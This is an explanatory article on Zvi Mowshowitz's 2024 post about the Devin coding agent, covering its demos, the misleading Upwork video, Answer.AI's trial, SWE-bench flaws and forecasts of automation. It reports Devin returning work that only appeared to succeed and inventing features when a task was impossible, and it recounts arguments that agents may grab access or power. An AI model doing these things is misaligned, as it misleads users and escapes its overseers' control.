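# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Devin coding agent, March 2024

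## Devin's launch and Mowshowitz's post

Devin is a coding agent, a language model that can plan a programming task, carry it out with tools such as a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and try again after seeing the result. The startup Cognition announced it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Six days later the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *On Devin* (2024) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument over AI risk takes place. Mowshowitz judged that the demonstrations were mostly real and that the full automation of software engineering was at least three to five years away. He warned that agents of this kind would harm some of their users and might eventually harm everyone.

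Mowshowitz told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it* that he had played the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living, bet on sports, founded a medical startup and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He said that his weekly posts on COVID later turned into weekly posts on AI, and that he had worried about AI's risk to human survival since about 2007. In his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, he publishes numbered weekly roundups of AI news, made up largely of other people's statements and his comments on them. Between roundups, he publishes posts on single subjects.

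### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so it can write a function but can't test it. A coding agent makes testing possible by adding scaffolding (prompts, tools and control code) around the model. When the model writes a command, the control code runs it and adds the output to the model's input, so the model can use that output when it writes the next command.

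Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), which the company posted three days after the launch, includes a run simple enough to follow from start to finish. The task was to fix a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It came from SWE-bench, a test made up of 2,294 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue is scored by whether the project's unit tests (short programs that check one piece of behaviour) pass after the system edits the code. Devin received the text of the bug report and a standard prompt asking it to edit the code. It had a copy of the project, a ready-to-use Python environment, a 45-minute limit, and no further human input.

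An agent turns an instruction like this into a plan, which for a small bug is little more than finding the right function, changing it and testing the change. The bug report suggested storing a value called `max_lower_bound` in one extra line just before the function returns. Devin's first edit inserted the line exactly as described, which was a mistake because nothing in the program had yet defined `max_lower_bound`. Devin then added the test code from the bug report to the project's test file and ran it, which produced errors. With the error messages in its input, the model made a second edit to correct the file, ran the test again and stopped when it passed.

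According to Cognition, Devin followed a faulty instruction to the letter in this run, which the company called "overalignment" with the user's preferences, and then corrected itself because it could run tests. Cognition also reported that 72% of Devin's successful runs lasted more than ten minutes, which it took as a sign that repeated attempts help. This is weak evidence, since slow tests would also make runs longer. The scikit-learn example is better evidence because it shows the error leading to the repair.

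The loop catches a mistake only if something in the environment exposes it. In another scikit-learn task, Devin had to add the same option to a set of dataset files. It changed several correctly but missed two. The benchmark's own tests would have revealed the omission, but Cognition applied them only after the run had ended, so Devin stopped with the job unfinished.

In early 2024 the coding tools that most programmers knew left this loop to the human. The best known, GitHub Copilot, had 1.3 million subscribers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024). Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”* described it as generating code in response to prompts and completing code that an engineer had started to type. Its makers designed it for a person who checks everything. One of the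 standards GitHub (2023) set for its experiments was that users should be able to spot a wrong suggestion easily and deal with it without losing much concentration.

A programmer using Copilot reads the suggestion, runs the program, sees the error and decides what to try next. With an agent, the programmer states the task and may look only at the finished work. Bloomberg's launch-day article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them*, gave the example of a request for a website mapping all the Italian restaurants in Sydney. Devin would search for the restaurants, collect their addresses and contact details, then build and publish the site, fixing bugs along the way. This way of working was new then. By February 2026, engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s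 Claude spark coding revolution*).

### What Cognition claimed

The announcement came from Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Wu described an agent with a command line, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach or damage. Devin would report its progress in real time and accept corrections while it worked. Wu illustrated its abilities with short examples, in which Devin

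- read a blog post and followed it to run an image-generation tool, producing pictures with concealed messages;
- built a website that simulates the Game of Life, added features as the user asked for them, and put the site online;
- found and fixed bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming;
- set up the fine-tuning of a language model from nothing but a link to a research repository;
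- dealt with a request in an open-source project, given only a link to the issue;
- repaired a fault in the logarithm calculations of sympy, a Python algebra system, as one of the SWE-bench tasks;
- wrote and debugged code to run a computer-vision model, and compiled a report on its output, for a job on Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers.

Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". In its launch post on X, Cognition (2024) went a little further, saying that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork" and had also passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies, which it did not name. The only claim with a measurement was a record on SWE-bench, where Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues, against a previous best of 1.96% for systems that also had to find the right files themselves. Wu also made broader claims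 without offering measurements, such as that Devin could carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions" and learn over time.

Wu also announced $21 million in funding from a round led by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and thanked supporters including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Bloomberg reported that Cognition had ten staff and had not officially existed until two months before the launch, though *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024) put its founding a little earlier. The company had no meaningful revenue. The funding round valued it at $350 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported that by the end of March it was in talks with investors at a valuation of up to $2 billion. Most outsiders could not try Devin to judge whether it justified that valuation, because Cognition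 gave early access to selected developers and asked everyone else to join a waiting list.

Cognition did not disclose which model Devin used or what method made it an effective agent. Wu credited "advances in long-term reasoning and planning" but gave no details, and the technical report mentions Devin's "underlying models" without naming any. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* guessed that the model was GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3, then the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 March The Wall Street Journal reported that Cognition had trained Devin "using AI models from OpenAI", which leaves unclear whether the agent ran on those models or learned from their output. Mowshowitz did not object to the secrecy, because he thought it both safe and commercially smart for the company to keep quiet about whatever breakthrough it had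 made.

### March 2024

Devin launched in a busy week for AI news. Mowshowitz's regular roundup, *AI #55*, came out on 14 March, two days after the launch. He left Devin out of it, writing that reports were "extremely promising" and that he hoped to have a separate post out soon. He also postponed covering the Gladstone Report, a 285-page document on AI policy. Even without them, the roundup was one of his longest, and he wrote in it that "you can definitely feel the acceleration." It also covered two other kinds of agent. Google DeepMind had introduced SIMA, which follows instructions in ordinary language inside video games, working only from the images on the screen and acting through mouse and keyboard. The robotics company Figure had shown a humanoid robot connected to a vision-language model from OpenAI, about two weeks after the companies announced their partnership.

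*AI #55* mentioned Devin in its section on jobs. Mowshowitz quoted one reader reacting to the launch who told office workers that they would be unemployed within five years, and another who expected to hire more engineers once agents could code on their own, because each engineer would get far more done. A third said both could be right at different times, since an engineer becomes a hundred times as productive when 99% of the work is automated but is no longer needed once the last 1% is automated too. Mowshowitz took much the same position in *On Devin*, describing the effect on jobs as one that "helps until it doesn't".

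Mowshowitz singled out one of Cognition's competitors, Magic, a San Francisco startup that had closed a $117 million funding round in February. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Daniel Gross supplied $100 million of it. Gross said Magic was building "a superhuman software engineer". Magic had yet to release a product, Freethink noted, and its plan seemed to depend on how much text a model can take in at once. The company claimed to have a prototype that could read 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8,000 for Copilot the previous August. Friedman said this capacity would let an AI programmer reason over an entire codebase. Magic was also training its own model, and has continued to develop its own models. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reported a recipe for training base models that needs less than a tenth of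 the computation of the recipes behind the leading open-weight models.

### The post

Mowshowitz wrote *On Devin* without having used Devin. He worked from Cognition's material, a video by a developer with early access, the Bloomberg article and many posts on X. He wrote that he would have loved to try such a tool but did not see how he would dare to run it on his own computer. Many of the post's nine sections are built around other people's remarks, which Mowshowitz answers, extends or makes fun of. Three of the headings are questions about what could go wrong, first subtly, then massively for the user, then massively for everyone.

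Mowshowitz assumes by default that companies pick demonstrations that flatter their products, but people with access vouched for Devin's demonstration, and he concluded that Devin was a large advance on earlier agents and that better models would soon improve it further. He expected it to do gradual damage even when it worked as intended, because AI systems seldom tell a manager that a project is a bad idea, and because they write code without making it easy to maintain, which builds up technical debt (future work created by code that runs now but is hard to understand or change). Giving such an agent unrestricted access to a computer also put files, accounts and money at risk, and Mowshowitz thought many people would skip the precautions unless the makers built them in. He did not think software engineering was close to full automation, because he thought producing large, maintainable systems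 was "AGI complete", meaning that it required general, human-level intelligence. Still, three to five years was "not very many years", and beyond that point he foresaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same, with a high chance that no humans would survive. He argued that agents might become dangerous even without it, since an agent that lacks the means to finish a task has reason to acquire more computing power, more access or influence over people, whatever the task. He said explicitly that these fears of extinction did not apply to Devin "as it exists right now", which he did not expect could build its own successor. He worried that companies were training their strongest models to write code while others worked to remove humans from the process, and that few of them seemed likely to bother with safeguards. He also expected an open-source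 imitation of Devin that anyone could use with any model whose weights were public.

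## Demonstration videos and users' reports

Mowshowitz had not used Devin, so his verdict depended on how much he trusted people who had. *On Devin* starts from a rule that the entrepreneur Austen Allred had just proposed, which is that everyone should assume a model is fake and does not work well yet if the company shows it only in tightly controlled demonstrations. Mowshowitz already assumed that demos were "supremely cherry-picked", and he objected only to Allred calling the rule new.

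The rule makes sense because a video of a success shows only that success is possible. Suppose an agent completes one task in seven, about the rate Cognition reported for Devin on SWE-bench. After about fifty attempts, its makers would have seven good videos, and a viewer could not tell them from seven videos of an agent that never fails. To estimate how often the agent succeeds, the viewer also needs to know about the other attempts.

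### The people who vouched for Devin

Mowshowitz relaxed the rule for Devin mainly because of Patrick Collison, whom he called "a credible source". Collison had written that the videos were not "just cherrypicked demos" and that he had found Devin "very impressive in practice". A LessWrong commenter on the post objected that Collison had a conflict of interest as an investor in Cognition, though he might still be credible.

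The reader was right about the investment. South Park Commons, another investor in the company, lists both Collison brothers as investors on its page *Cognition*. The page is undated, but its list includes all ten people whom Wu thanked for their "support" in the launch announcement. That support was probably money, so Collison probably already had a stake when he praised Devin. Mowshowitz did not mention the stake. Collison may have invested because Devin impressed him, but he stood to gain if readers believed him, and he described no task that they could check.

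Mckay Wrigley, a developer with early access, recorded himself using Devin for half an hour, which left less room for selection than a two-minute clip from the company. Mowshowitz thought the session did not look cherry-picked, but he discounted it a little for the "publication effect" (people with dull results are less likely to post them) and a little more for Wrigley's temperament, describing him as someone "for whom everything is always great". Wrigley's replies support that description. He answered "Exactly" when a follower imagined telling a future agent to solve cold fusion and then walking away for six months.

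Mowshowitz said of Ashlee Vance's Bloomberg article only that it contained "further evidence". Vance was a reporter, not an investor or a fan, but his article came out on launch day, when only outsiders whom Cognition had given access could have seen Devin work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* listed the Bloomberg headline among that week's sensational ones and described it as surprising from a usually reserved outlet.

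All three people got access to Devin through the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent users would be. It still supports the claim Mowshowitz stressed most, that Devin was far better than earlier agents at carrying out long tasks, adapting as it went and fixing its mistakes. A person can judge that from a few sessions but needs many more to find out whether Devin works most of the time. Mowshowitz left that question open, writing that "we don't know" whether Devin had all the abilities people attributed to it.

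### Why sell an AI engineer?

Some sceptics pointed to Cognition's business rather than its videos, arguing that Devin might not be that good if the company was selling it. Mowshowitz quoted a poster named Anton, who asked what would stop a company with a working AI engineer from running a thousand copies and "building everything" itself.

Mowshowitz compared this to the case against people who sell betting tips. He accepted that a company's willingness to sell a product puts an upper limit on how good it can be, but he thought the limit was "still quite high". Customers can use an agent on projects that would make no sense to hand to an outside company. A firm that wanted to build everything itself would also need managers, architects and ideas, which an AI programmer does not supply. Customers also produce data that the company can use to improve the product.

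These are good replies, and the betting comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tip loses value as more people bet on it, whereas a bank's software works just as well if a hospital buys some too. Shawn Wang, a developer and conference organiser known as swyx, made the point about data more strongly on the Changelog podcast later in 2024. Wang thought Cognition's best protection against imitators was its head start in observing how people work with such agents. The company could also both sell Devin and use it. Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with Wu, said that a team of Devins was producing 25% of Cognition's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase.

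Anton's question is a stronger objection to calling Devin a software engineer. If people still have to decide what to build and whether it is worth building, an agent that writes the code does only part of the job. Cognition's best-known video had problems on this point.

### The Upwork video

In *AI #58* (2024), his roundup of 4 April, Mowshowitz described a kind of demonstration that he trusted more. When a poster called Deedy met the founder of a startup competing with Devin, the founder asked Deedy to describe an app. Deedy chose a version of Dory, a tool that Google uses internally to collect audience questions at large presentations and let people vote on them. Twenty minutes later the app was fully functional. Mowshowitz called this "a much better demo than an actual demo", because Deedy had supplied the specification and the founder could hardly have prepared a trick. That reasoning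 holds for Deedy, but people who only read Deedy's post don't know how many other visitors watched the same system fail.

Cognition's Upwork video seemed to pass this test, since a client on a public marketplace had written the job description. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years of experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail.

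The client wanted to run a set of computer-vision models that detect damage to roads. In the listing, as quoted in 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client asked for an estimate and "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS" (a server rented from Amazon). Cognition gave Devin only the listing's opening sentence, about wanting to use the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin got a model running and compiled a report on its output, but never wrote the instructions.

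Gun.io's *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) reproduces Brown's list of what those instructions should have covered. The list includes which type of server and operating system to choose, how to install the models and their dependencies, how to move data onto the server and results off it, and, because the code was four years old, how to update it for current versions of Python or recreate the old environment. A freelancer would have settled some of this by talking to the client. Brown considered that conversation the hardest and most time-consuming part of a developer's job, and thought AI could not do it. The client, Felipe, later posted a video on what Devin had got wrong. According to 80 Level, the freelancer was supposed to get the different software versions to work together, which Felipe had been unable to do.

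The footage also shows Devin finding and repairing errors. Brown found that these were in code Devin had written during the job, not in the client's repository, as it appeared. Brown said he got the same results just by setting up a suitable server and running "literally two commands with the right paths". This took him about half an hour, while Stephanie Palazzolo, writing about the video in The Information, reported that Devin took more than six hours.

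The comparison is a little unfair to Devin, because the six hours may include waiting, and an agent's hours can be much cheaper than an engineer's. Still, Devin spent much of that time on unnecessary work that a client would have had to read through.

Futurism quotes Brown calling Devin's performance "kind of impressive". He objected to the company's statement that viewers would see Devin get paid for doing work, which he called "just a lie". He also noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, a sign that Cognition had searched for this kind of job, though Gun.io pointed out that this isn't damning in itself.

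Devin's run was real, but Cognition falsely presented the job as completed. Allred's rule, read as a warning about cherry-picking, would not have exposed this main fault, because a viewer who assumed that Devin had failed at nineteen other jobs would still have believed that it had done this one. Mowshowitz repeated the claim, writing that Devin could sometimes do "actual real jobs on Upwork" with no more than a prompt to figure it out (he also confused these jobs with the benchmark). The short prompt made this sound more impressive, but it was short because Cognition had left out what the client asked for. Brown's analysis came weeks after *On Devin*, though it relied on footage that Cognition had released at launch.

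Wang said on Changelog that one of Cognition's nine videos had overclaimed, and that the person who made it had admitted this and apologised. He compared the video to a game trailer that shows how the makers hope the game will feel, and explained that a human had carried the job from Upwork to Devin. Wang was relaying the apology second-hand, but he had access to Devin himself and called it the most significant agent yet seen outside OpenAI. One of the hosts answered that he would remember a company lying in its marketing, and that he had to take Wang's word for the rest because he was still on the waiting list.

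Wang said he had no vested interest in Devin, although Cognition had recently spoken at his conference. He also named Collison and Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as admirers of Devin "who cannot be bought", but both men are on South Park Commons' list of investors.

Kate Clark reported in The Information that Founders Fund had led a $175 million investment in Cognition at the $2 billion valuation discussed in March, even after the company "appeared to flub its product launch".

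### Answer.AI's month with Devin

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) gives a fuller record of ordinary use. The three worked at Answer.AI, which regularly tries out AI tools for developers, and had found few detailed accounts by people who had used Devin. They gave it 20 tasks, mostly from their own work, and published the outcome of each. Cognition did not help choose the tasks or decide which results to show.

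Devin succeeded at its first two tasks in the trial, but at only one of the other 18. The first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into Google Sheets. Devin read the documentation for both services, guided the user through the menus to set up access, and delivered a correct spreadsheet in about an hour. The user spent only a few minutes on the task. Working entirely from his phone, Whitaker then had Devin build a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

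| Type of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Some of the failures would have looked like successes on video. The team asked for a simple example of a visual theme for web pages, and Devin returned a link to an app that seemed to work. When a team member tried to change the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours on the screen were the defaults. On another task, Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, inventing features as it went. Railway does not allow this, and Devin should have said so. The team marked that task inconclusive.

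Other attempts took more time than they saved. One team member worked for several hours with Devin on a feature that checks user input against a database, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. Futurism read the findings of Answer.AI and Brown together as showing that Devin was far slower than any human coder. That overstates the evidence, because this is the only task for which Answer.AI gave a human time to compare.

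Husain and colleagues could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. Devin failed all five tasks in the table that involved modifying an existing project, but this could be chance, because with only three successes among 20 tasks, a given group of five has about a 40% chance of containing none. Three of those five tasks also involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks, which Answer.AI relies on and Devin could not learn to use. A team without nbdev might have had better results.

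For the same reason, 15% is a poor estimate of Devin's general success rate. The 20 tasks were not a random sample of programming work, and the people who chose them also judged the results. They counted some research on building a chat bot as a success although the code was partly wrong, because they had wanted only a general idea of how to do it. Even with a random sample, three successes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The team preferred Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the AI step by step, but did not try the same 20 tasks in it.

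Although the trial was small, it is strong evidence that a competent team could not rely on Devin to complete its everyday work. Mowshowitz had asked how anyone could "know you can rely on the results for practical purposes", and in Answer.AI's experience the user had to check everything. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

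These results describe Devin as it was around the end of 2024. Cognition reported in *More Devins in More Places* (May 2026) that business use had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year and that revenue was running at $492 million a year. Many customers evidently now find Devin worth paying for, but sales figures don't measure how many of its tasks succeed.

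## The SWE-bench result and the timeline for automating software engineering

Devin's score on SWE-bench is a success rate, which can't be worked out from Cognition's videos or sales. The company also published its scoring code and Devin's edits so outsiders could check the score. Mowshowitz was impressed by the score but misread what it measured.

### How SWE-bench scores an edit

Each SWE-bench problem is based on a software change that somebody has already made. A user reports a fault or asks for a feature on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A contributor answers with a pull request that changes the code and adds at least one test, which must fail on the old code and pass on the new. The system under test gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the contributor's fix or the tests.

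One problem Cognition described comes from sympy, the Python algebra system. Sympy's floor and ceiling functions, which round a number down or up to a whole number, were not compared correctly with other values when a quantity was specified only as positive or negative. A correct fix had to change both functions and cover four comparisons (greater than, less than, and the "or equal to" version of each). Devin edited a different function, frac, and changed only "greater than". To grade each attempt, Cognition undid any changes Devin had made to the test files, added the hidden tests and ran them. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, so Devin failed, and it would have failed even with three of the four comparisons right.

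Cognition ran Devin on a random sample of 570 of SWE-bench's 2,294 issues, and it resolved 79, or 13.86%. The standard error is √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or about 1.45 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%. Many of the successful edits changed a single line. One LessWrong commenter wrote that if the sample problem in Mowshowitz's post was typical, the benchmark was "hilariously easy".

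Devin had 45 minutes per issue and was not told which files to edit. Cognition deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix, and reviewed the successful runs to make sure it had not found the answer online. The company acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had been trained on code from these popular projects, but said the models it was comparing Devin with had the same advantage.

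Those comparisons are looser than the launch suggested. Both earlier records belonged to Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. In the unassisted test, where it scored 1.96%, a separate search program picked out files whose text resembled the issue, and Claude 2 wrote a fix from those. If the search missed the right file, the model had little chance. In the assisted test, where it scored 4.80%, Claude 2 received exactly the files that needed editing. It could not run its code and try again in either test. Devin could, but unlike the assisted model, it was not told which files to edit. Cognition said in its technical report that neither baseline was strictly comparable.

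Wu had been less careful in the announcement, which compared Devin with the 1.96% score and said in a note that all the other models were assisted. That was true of the 4.80% score but not of the 1.96%. A reader Mowshowitz quoted took the note to mean that Devin's result was "even more impressive", because the other models had received guidance, but did not mention that only Devin could test its work. Since Cognition did not name Devin's model, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from the scaffolding and how much from using a better model than Claude 2. Even so, Devin scored nearly three times the assisted result, a large improvement for a system that had to find the files itself.

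Cognition also tried giving Devin the hidden tests along with the issue. Devin then solved 23% of a sample of 100, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. Cognition said that this result could not be compared with other SWE-bench scores. The result suggests that some of Devin's failures came from not knowing what the tests would check. In one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the test checks the exact wording of an error message, which a programmer who hadn't seen the test would have to guess.

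### The mistake about Upwork

Mowshowitz mistakenly treated Devin's 13.8% score on SWE-bench as its success rate on Upwork jobs. He wrote that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork "13.8% of the time", and later supposed that these were the easiest 13.8% of Upwork projects. A commenter pointed out that SWE-bench consists of issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects, not Upwork jobs. The announcement may have contributed to the confusion, because its claim about Upwork came directly before the benchmark score.

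The mistake still spread to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader posted a summary by the language model Claude 3 Opus that repeated the claim that Devin could complete 13.8% of "real-world coding tasks on Upwork". The reader also asked what to email to members of the European Parliament.

Cognition never published a success rate for Upwork, only the video of one job. A SWE-bench issue comes with a written problem, an existing project and a hidden test used to check the solution. A freelance client may have only a rough idea of what they want, and the freelancer has to work out the rest. SWE-bench mostly measures the ability to write correct code from a specification, which another commenter on the post called "the relatively easy part" of software engineering. The commenter said the hard part was deciding what the code should do.

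Correcting the error strengthens Mowshowitz's main conclusion. He argued that even an agent able to do 13.8% of Upwork projects would not be close to automating software engineering, and an agent that fixes 13.86% of well-described faults is further from it. His view that AI was closer to that goal than it had looked a week earlier also holds, because Devin did improve on earlier systems.

### The bet on 80%

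One commenter under the post predicted that within six months someone would build an agent scoring at least 80% on SWE-bench, almost six times Devin's score, and had an even-money bet on it with a friend. Another commenter doubted that 80% was possible, because the hidden tests often depend on details of the original fix, such as a method name that the issue doesn't mention. The bettor lost, paid the friend, and concluded that SWE-bench was "so broken it was likely impossible for me to win", though the bet would have been lost even if the benchmark had been sound.

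Later checks by OpenAI support the objection. About a month before the bet expired, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a human-checked subset of the problems. Three software experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 were kept, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A flawed problem can still be solvable, but if even three in ten of the discarded problems were impossible as written, no system could have reached 80% on the full 1,699 without lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers.

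With about a month of the bet left, another commenter had fitted a curve to past scores, a method they called "very naive", and projected 80% by November 2025. The record passed 80% that month, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November (Zero Shot Press, *The Autonomous Frontier*), scored 80.9% (Clauday, *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*). But that score was on SWE-bench Verified, not the original benchmark that Devin took, and the projection hit the exact month partly by luck. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress published in April 2025, was less accurate on the same benchmark. As Aaron Staley noted in a reply to tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), its trend required 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%.

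By then SWE-bench scores were becoming less meaningful. OpenAI audited 138 problems in the Verified set that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set). If nobody can solve those from the information given, a model cannot legitimately score much above 84%. In one faulty problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. The LessWrong commenter had complained about exactly this kind of fault.

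Some models could also recall the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one issue from a snippet of its text, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another problem and its fix from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

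SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test, has longer and more realistic tasks, so a model that remembered nothing from either test could still do worse on it. Claude Opus 4.5's score of only 45.9% on Pro therefore does not support Clauday's conclusion that "half the apparent skill was leakage".

When OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement, the best score on its 731 public tasks was already rising. It went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. To score 80.3%, a model must pass at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, so the faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

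A model is less likely to have already seen the answers when the code is private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as getting billing right and migrating customers. The best of the eight set-ups tested, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, too few to show how agents do on private code in general. The result is still a reason not to treat a score of 80% on a public benchmark as the share of programming work that agents can do, which would repeat the Upwork mistake.

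### Three to five years

Mowshowitz took the numbers in his forecast from Bindu Reddy, who had written that AI was "NOWHERE near automating software engineering" and that such automation was "at least 3-5 years away". A poster named Claudiu replied that this was not long for someone in their twenties who had just entered the field and was about half a century from retirement. Mowshowitz agreed with Reddy's estimate and Claudiu's reply.

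Three to five years from the post is March 2027 to March 2029. The words "at least" mean the forecast has no latest date, so only full automation before March 2027 would clearly refute it. Mowshowitz also did not say what would count as full automation. By early 2026, some engineers at large technology companies were reporting that they no longer typed code, but an engineer in that position may still decide what to build and be responsible for whether it works.

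Mowshowitz was cautious because he thought building large, maintainable systems was a very long way from making reliable small fixes, and was AGI complete. If that is right, a rising SWE-bench score does not show how close software engineering is to being automated, because the benchmark does not test most of what remains. He still expected, correctly, that agents would improve a great deal once GPT-5 and its rivals arrived.

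One commenter disputed the order of events, guessing that AI research would be easier to automate than developing and maintaining a large application like Photoshop. In that case, AI systems might be improving their successors while human engineers still had jobs, so the loss of those jobs would come too late to serve as a warning.

### METR's time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures progress in a way that is easier to compare with a forecast in years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at it half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave models the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude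 Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means it would fail about half of five-hour jobs, so a user could not safely hand it one.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Recent progress has been faster. Zero Shot Press notes that the longest horizon more than doubled between August and November 2025, and Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

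METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to its researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Extending both rates from there gives these horizons for the two ends of Mowshowitz's window:

| Doubling time | March 2027 | March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 114 hours | about 7,300 hours (three and a half working years) |
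| 7 months | about 43 hours | about 470 hours (twelve working weeks) |

If the faster rate holds, by the end of the window a model would complete half of all checkable tasks that take a skilled person three and a half years. At the slower rate, models would still be far from able to complete the longest projects.

Uncertainty about the starting point has a fairly small effect on the timeline. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not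 test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

Single measurements of a model's time horizon are also noisy. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called the software forecasts "much too conservative". But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

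More seriously, horizons on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months at the faster doubling rate. Naam found that the gap was growing, so the delay would be longer.

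METR's own results suggest that the gap may come from work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the answer, which works well for code with tests but less well for choosing a research direction. Much of what Mowshowitz called AGI complete is also hard to check, since no test today can show whether a design will be easy to change in three years.

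Mowshowitz now expects events to move fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In 2024 he had expected software engineering to be automated before that stage, so the extrapolation would place automation in the first year of his old window. The 2026 piece responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly, and Mowshowitz allowed that it could be wrong.

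Full automation before March 2027 looks very unlikely. Even on the faster trend, a model at that point would still fail half of the tasks that take a person almost three weeks, and engineers maintain some systems for years. Automation by March 2029 is plausible if the gains spread from checkable tasks to tasks that need judgement. Reddy's estimate has so far held up better than the words "nowhere near".

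## The predicted harms and what deployed coding agents have done

The harms Mowshowitz predicted do not depend on his timeline, because an agent can do damage without replacing engineers. The harms in *On Devin* range from bad code to human extinction, and there is less evidence for the more severe ones.

### Code that works but is hard to change

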